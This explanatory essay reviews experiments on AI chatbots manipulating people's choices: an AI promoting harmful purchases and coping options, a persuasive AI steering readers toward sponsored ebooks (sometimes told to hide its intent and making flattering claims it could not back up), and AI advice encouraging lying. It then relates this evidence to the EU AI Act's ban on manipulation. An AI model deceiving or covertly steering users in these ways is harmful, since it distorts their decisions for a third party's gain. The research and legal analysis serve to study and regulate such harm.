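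| Purchases | Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Purchases | Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Emotional problems | Harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems | Shift to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems | Stayed with the best option | 37.6% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| Emotional problems | Stayed with a harmful option | 21.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

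These figures come from the paper's detailed results. For purchases, the abstract gives slightly different figures, 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the manipulative one.

The manipulative AI raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points compared with the neutral AI in both kinds of decision. The statistical tests treated each person's three decisions as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the differences would still be about three standard errors from zero if each person counted only once.

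Switching from one harmful option to another isn't clearly a loss, so people's final choices are more informative. For purchases, about 48% chose the best option after talking to the neutral AI, compared with 15% after talking to the manipulative one. For emotional problems, the figures were 66% and 37%.

So even with an AI that was meant to help, about half of the purchase decisions ended on a "harmful" option. One likely reason is that some of those options weren't very harmful. The over-budget fitness tracker cost $160, only $10 more than the user wanted to pay. It had extra health sensors and a slightly higher customer rating than the supposedly best tracker. The user also had an iPhone, and the supposedly best tracker worked better with Android phones. In the scenario about poor self-image, the "harmful" option that the AI promoted included watching favorite shows and seeing friends.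 The measure therefore counts both falling for a probable scam and making a defensible choice as harmful outcomes.

The study also had no group that skipped the conversation, so the comparison combines the damage done by the manipulative AI with the help given by the neutral one. The average ratings roughly separate the two effects. For purchases, the best option's rating rose by 1.0 point after the neutral conversation and fell by 0.6 after the manipulative one. For emotional problems, it rose by 1.0 and fell by only 0.2. Much of the gap in ratings of the best option therefore comes from the neutral AI's good advice. The clearest sign of active steering is that the rating of the option the manipulative AI promoted rose by about 1.5 points in both kinds of decision, but barely changed with the neutral AI.

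Because the decisions were imagined, Sabour and colleagues could test an AI that promoted apparent scams and doubtful supplements without anyone buying them. They could also judge the result against at least the budget and purpose stated in the user's request. In ordinary life, researchers can't easily know whether a $160 tracker is right for someone.

The drawback was that participants had nothing to lose and were playing a role, with a budget and worries that weren't their own. Everyone received about £8, and the top 10% received a £2 bonus for the quality of their conversations and for finishing on time, regardless of which options they preferred. The unanswered question about hypothetical bias in treatment effects is whether people would resist the AI more with their own money at stake or follow it just as readily.

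Researchers could solve part of this problem cheaply by paying participants £1 for each decision in which they choose the option that best meets the user's stated needs. The products would still be imaginary, but anyone the AI misled would miss out on real money. This would work only for decisions with a clear right answer, so researchers would also have to replace the debatable ones.

The study probably also missed the people most at risk. To avoid causing distress, the researchers excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate with bad advice about coping or weight loss.

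### A book that people expected to receive

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive their chosen book after the study. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", and the researchers compared five ways of promoting the sponsored books.

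| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book instead of taking $1 | Change in keeping after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine that put sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| AI that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| AI that tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
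| Persuasive AI with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive AI with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Persuasion raised the rate to 61.2%, nearly three times the rate with the search engine. The neutral AI is a better comparison than the search engine because it used the same chat interface as the persuasive AI and differed only in its instructions. The rate was 34.4 percentage points higher with persuasion than with the neutral AI, so persuasion must have changed the choices of at least roughly a third of participants.

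Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive AI reported noticing any bias, and only 14.6% of those whose AI had instructions to hide its intent did. Labels raised the share who noticed bias to 39.9% but didn't significantly reduce the number of sponsored choices.

After collecting the data, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the ebooks, so they paid participants the retail price in cash. This shouldn't have affected the choices, because participants and researchers had both expected the books to arrive.

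### What keeping the book reveals

The researchers next offered each participant $1 in place of the chosen book. If persuasion had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money. In a pilot, nearly everyone took a $2 offer, so the researchers lowered it, which left more room to detect a difference.

People who had talked to the persuasive AI kept their books slightly more often than people who had used the search engine (37.6% compared with 33.1%), but none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI genuinely convinced people rather than just getting them to go along with it.

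That may be right, but bad information can also convince people. The persuasive AI made flattering claims that couldn't be confirmed from the catalog, such as claims about critical reception, 43 percentage points more often about sponsored books than about others. It also often discouraged people from choosing the alternatives. A reader who believes an invented claim about a book's reviews has a reason both to choose the book and to refuse $1 for it. The keep-or-cash decision can't be an independent check on the conversation, because the conversation influenced it too.

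The result also does not rule out a substantial loss among the people whom the AI redirected. The 95% confidence interval for the persuasive AI's effect on keeping, compared with search and adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from −4.7 to +13.8 points. Persuasion redirected about 39% of people. If it affected keeping only among them, an overall drop of 4.7 points would mean a drop of about 12 points in that group. The data are also compatible with no loss or a gain.

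A single cash offer is also a crude measure of value. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $5 to her, but the AI steered her to one worth $3. She would turn down an offer below $3 for either book, so the $2 loss wouldn't appear in the results. Researchers could detect it with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, by asking for the least she would accept to give the book up.

But the keep-or-cash decision puts a rough limit on the harm. In the search group, where no AI had persuaded anyone, about two-thirds preferred $1 to the book they had just picked. Because of random assignment, a similar share of the persuasion group would have valued the book they would have chosen without persuasion at less than $1. Steering those people to a different book can't have left them more than $1 worse off.

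The same participants rated their chance of reading the chosen book within a month at more than 4 out of 5 on average, but most then gave the book up for a dollar. A study that recorded only their stated intentions would have greatly overestimated how much they wanted the book.

### Is a sponsored book a worse book?

In the chat conditions, the software found the five books that best matched each search and sponsored one of them at random. A sponsored book was therefore as good a match, on average, as the other four, but steering people toward it could still be harmful.

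Suppose a reader sees five books worth $2, $1.50, $1, 50 cents and nothing to her. Left alone, she picks the $2 book. If the sponsored book is a random one of the five, it is worth $1 to her on average, so an AI that always sold her that book would cost her an average of $1. But if she can't tell from the descriptions which book she would enjoy, her own choice may be little better than a random one, and the AI's steering would cost her almost nothing.

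Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used simulated shoppers to separate steering from harm. Li fixed each shopper's preferences in advance and could therefore calculate which of two products was better for them. An AI asked a question designed to favor the sponsored product, which raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70% across 40 cases. In the 24 cases where the sponsored product wasn't the best choice, the shopper's score fell by an average of 0.09, on a scale where buying nothing scores 0.24. In the other 16, where it was the best choice, the score didn't change.

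No real people took part, so those numbers can't be used to estimate harm to shoppers. But the same approach would work with human readers. Researchers could ask people to rate neutral descriptions of all the books before the conversation, then check whether the AI moved them away from the books they had rated highest. They could also ask a month later which books people had read and enjoyed.

Real sponsorship isn't random. A seller might pay most to promote products with high profit margins, which could be worse value for buyers, or it might pay to reach the people most likely to enjoy the product. Assigning sponsorship at random avoids both possibilities, so it works well for measuring influence but less well for predicting harm.

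### Changing one's mind after the reveal

After the keep-or-cash decision, the researchers explained the purpose of the study, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. They carried out only the second choice. In the persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had first chosen to keep their books switched to cash, and five switched the other way. The share choosing to keep their books fell by 5.2 percentage points.

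Reversals like this are appealing evidence of manipulation because participants judge their own choices. Someone who gives up a book after learning how the AI promoted it seems to be rejecting the AI's influence. The drop was also about 4 points larger than in the search group, a statistically significant difference.

However, the group whose AI merely showed sponsored books first had a drop of 3.2 points. The average drop across the three persuasion groups was only about 2 points larger, and the margin of error was slightly bigger than that difference. The persuasion groups also contained many more people who had chosen a sponsored book and could regret it. Relative to the number of sponsored choices, their drop was, if anything, smaller. Much of the reversal may therefore be a reaction to learning that a chatbot had a commercial motive, rather than to what it said.

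People who had seen warnings and labels from the start reversed their choices just as often as people who hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants learned more from the debriefing, which presented the study as research on manipulation, than from the labels. The debriefing may also have made giving up the book seem like the right answer. An annoyed participant might reject a book she would have enjoyed.

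Keeping the book also doesn't prove that someone was unharmed. The reveal identified the sponsored books but didn't give people a fair description of the others, and people could exchange their book only for $1, not for a different book. A better test would show people all the books again with neutral descriptions and let them swap. If people from the persuasion group swapped more often than people from the neutral chat group, and moved back towards books they had preferred earlier, that would be good evidence that the AI had led them to worse choices.

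Researchers can also study somewhat larger stakes if they let people reverse their decisions. A researcher could let participants commit £20 of their earnings to a poor investment, explain how the AI had steered them, then ask them to decide again and carry out only the second decision. The first decision would feel real when they made it. But some people would probably stick with the bad investment even after the explanation, so the researcher would need to limit or refund their losses. Participants who learned that their first decision didn't count might also take the next study less seriously.

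### Lying for a small profit

An older experiment instead studied lying for money, which is wrong in itself even when the stakes are tiny. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, which nobody could check. Each reported point was worth 50p, up to £3 for a six, and the researchers paid a random tenth of participants.

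Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, but they had no conversation with its source. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, an open language model that is primitive by today's standards.

Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them lied without any advice. Among people who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice, AI advice to be dishonest raised the average to 4.59, and AI advice to be honest left it at 4.00. Human advice had similar effects. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

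Without advice, 20.7% of people reported rolling a six, compared with 32.4% of those given dishonest AI advice. An honest group would report a six about 16.7% of the time. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, then about 5% of people who rolled another number falsely reported a six without advice, and about 19% did so with dishonest advice. These are group estimates, because the researchers couldn't identify individual liars.

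This design avoids much of the trade-off between severity and reality because the victims are the researchers, who agreed to lose the money. The private roll also protected participants from exposure. Leib and colleagues cite research in which lying in this task correlated with fare dodging and unjustified absence from work, so the task has some connection to dishonesty elsewhere.

But lying paid better, so the advice didn't move people against their financial interests. The result is evidence that AI text can encourage people to do wrong, which is a different harm from leading them into a bad deal. It isn't clearly evidence of manipulation, because the advice openly recommended a course of action and people may have welcomed an excuse. Participants who read advice encouraging dishonesty rated lying as more justifiable, and some may have assumed the researchers didn't mind if they followed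 it.

### What European law requires

Under certain conditions, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the amendment added two paragraphs of prohibitions to Article 5. The ban on harmful manipulation remains in force.

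The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system must meet all of the conditions. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each condition.

| Condition | Relevant evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Its instructions and transcripts of its conversations |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | What people understood, what false beliefs they held, and whether they noticed the influence |
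| They take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken | The treatment effect on a choice or an act |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The size and likelihood of the loss |

An attitude rating alone can't satisfy these conditions, because a changed opinion isn't a decision. The book experiment is strong evidence on whether people decide differently, because it compared randomly assigned groups making choices they expected to be real. Its transcripts and low detection rates are also evidence about the technique and how well informed people were. But an unwanted ebook is at most a minor harm.

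The harms regulators have in mind are much worse. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of chatbots that promote self-harm. It also lists systems that target older people with scams, under a separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The apparent scams in Sabour and colleagues' scenarios are closer to these cases, but nobody in that experiment lost anything.

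Hypothetical choices may still be relevant, because the law also covers harm that is "reasonably likely". If an AI persuades people to favor a fake product in an imagined situation, that is some reason to expect it could sell them one. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people would make the same choice with their own money. Researchers could look for evidence of this by offering real and hypothetical versions of less harmful purchases. If the AI affected real and hypothetical choices equally at $1, $5 and $20, a hypothetical result for a $200 scam would be more credible, though applying it to real purchases would still be an extrapolation.

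Article 5 also covers harm to other people, so an act can matter legally even if the person who does it profits. The die-roll task involves this kind of harm, though a false claim worth at most £3 is far too small to count as significant. The text also mentions harm to groups. If a shopping assistant cost each of a million customers $1, an experiment could estimate the loss per customer, but lawyers would have to decide whether the losses add up to significant harm.

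The most direct evidence of harm may already exist inside companies. An online shop that randomly gives some customers a persuasive assistant and others a neutral one can compare what the two groups buy with their own money, and how many later return the goods, cancel subscriptions or complain. University researchers couldn't ethically cause large losses in order to study them, but regulators could ask for records from companies whose customers have already suffered such losses.
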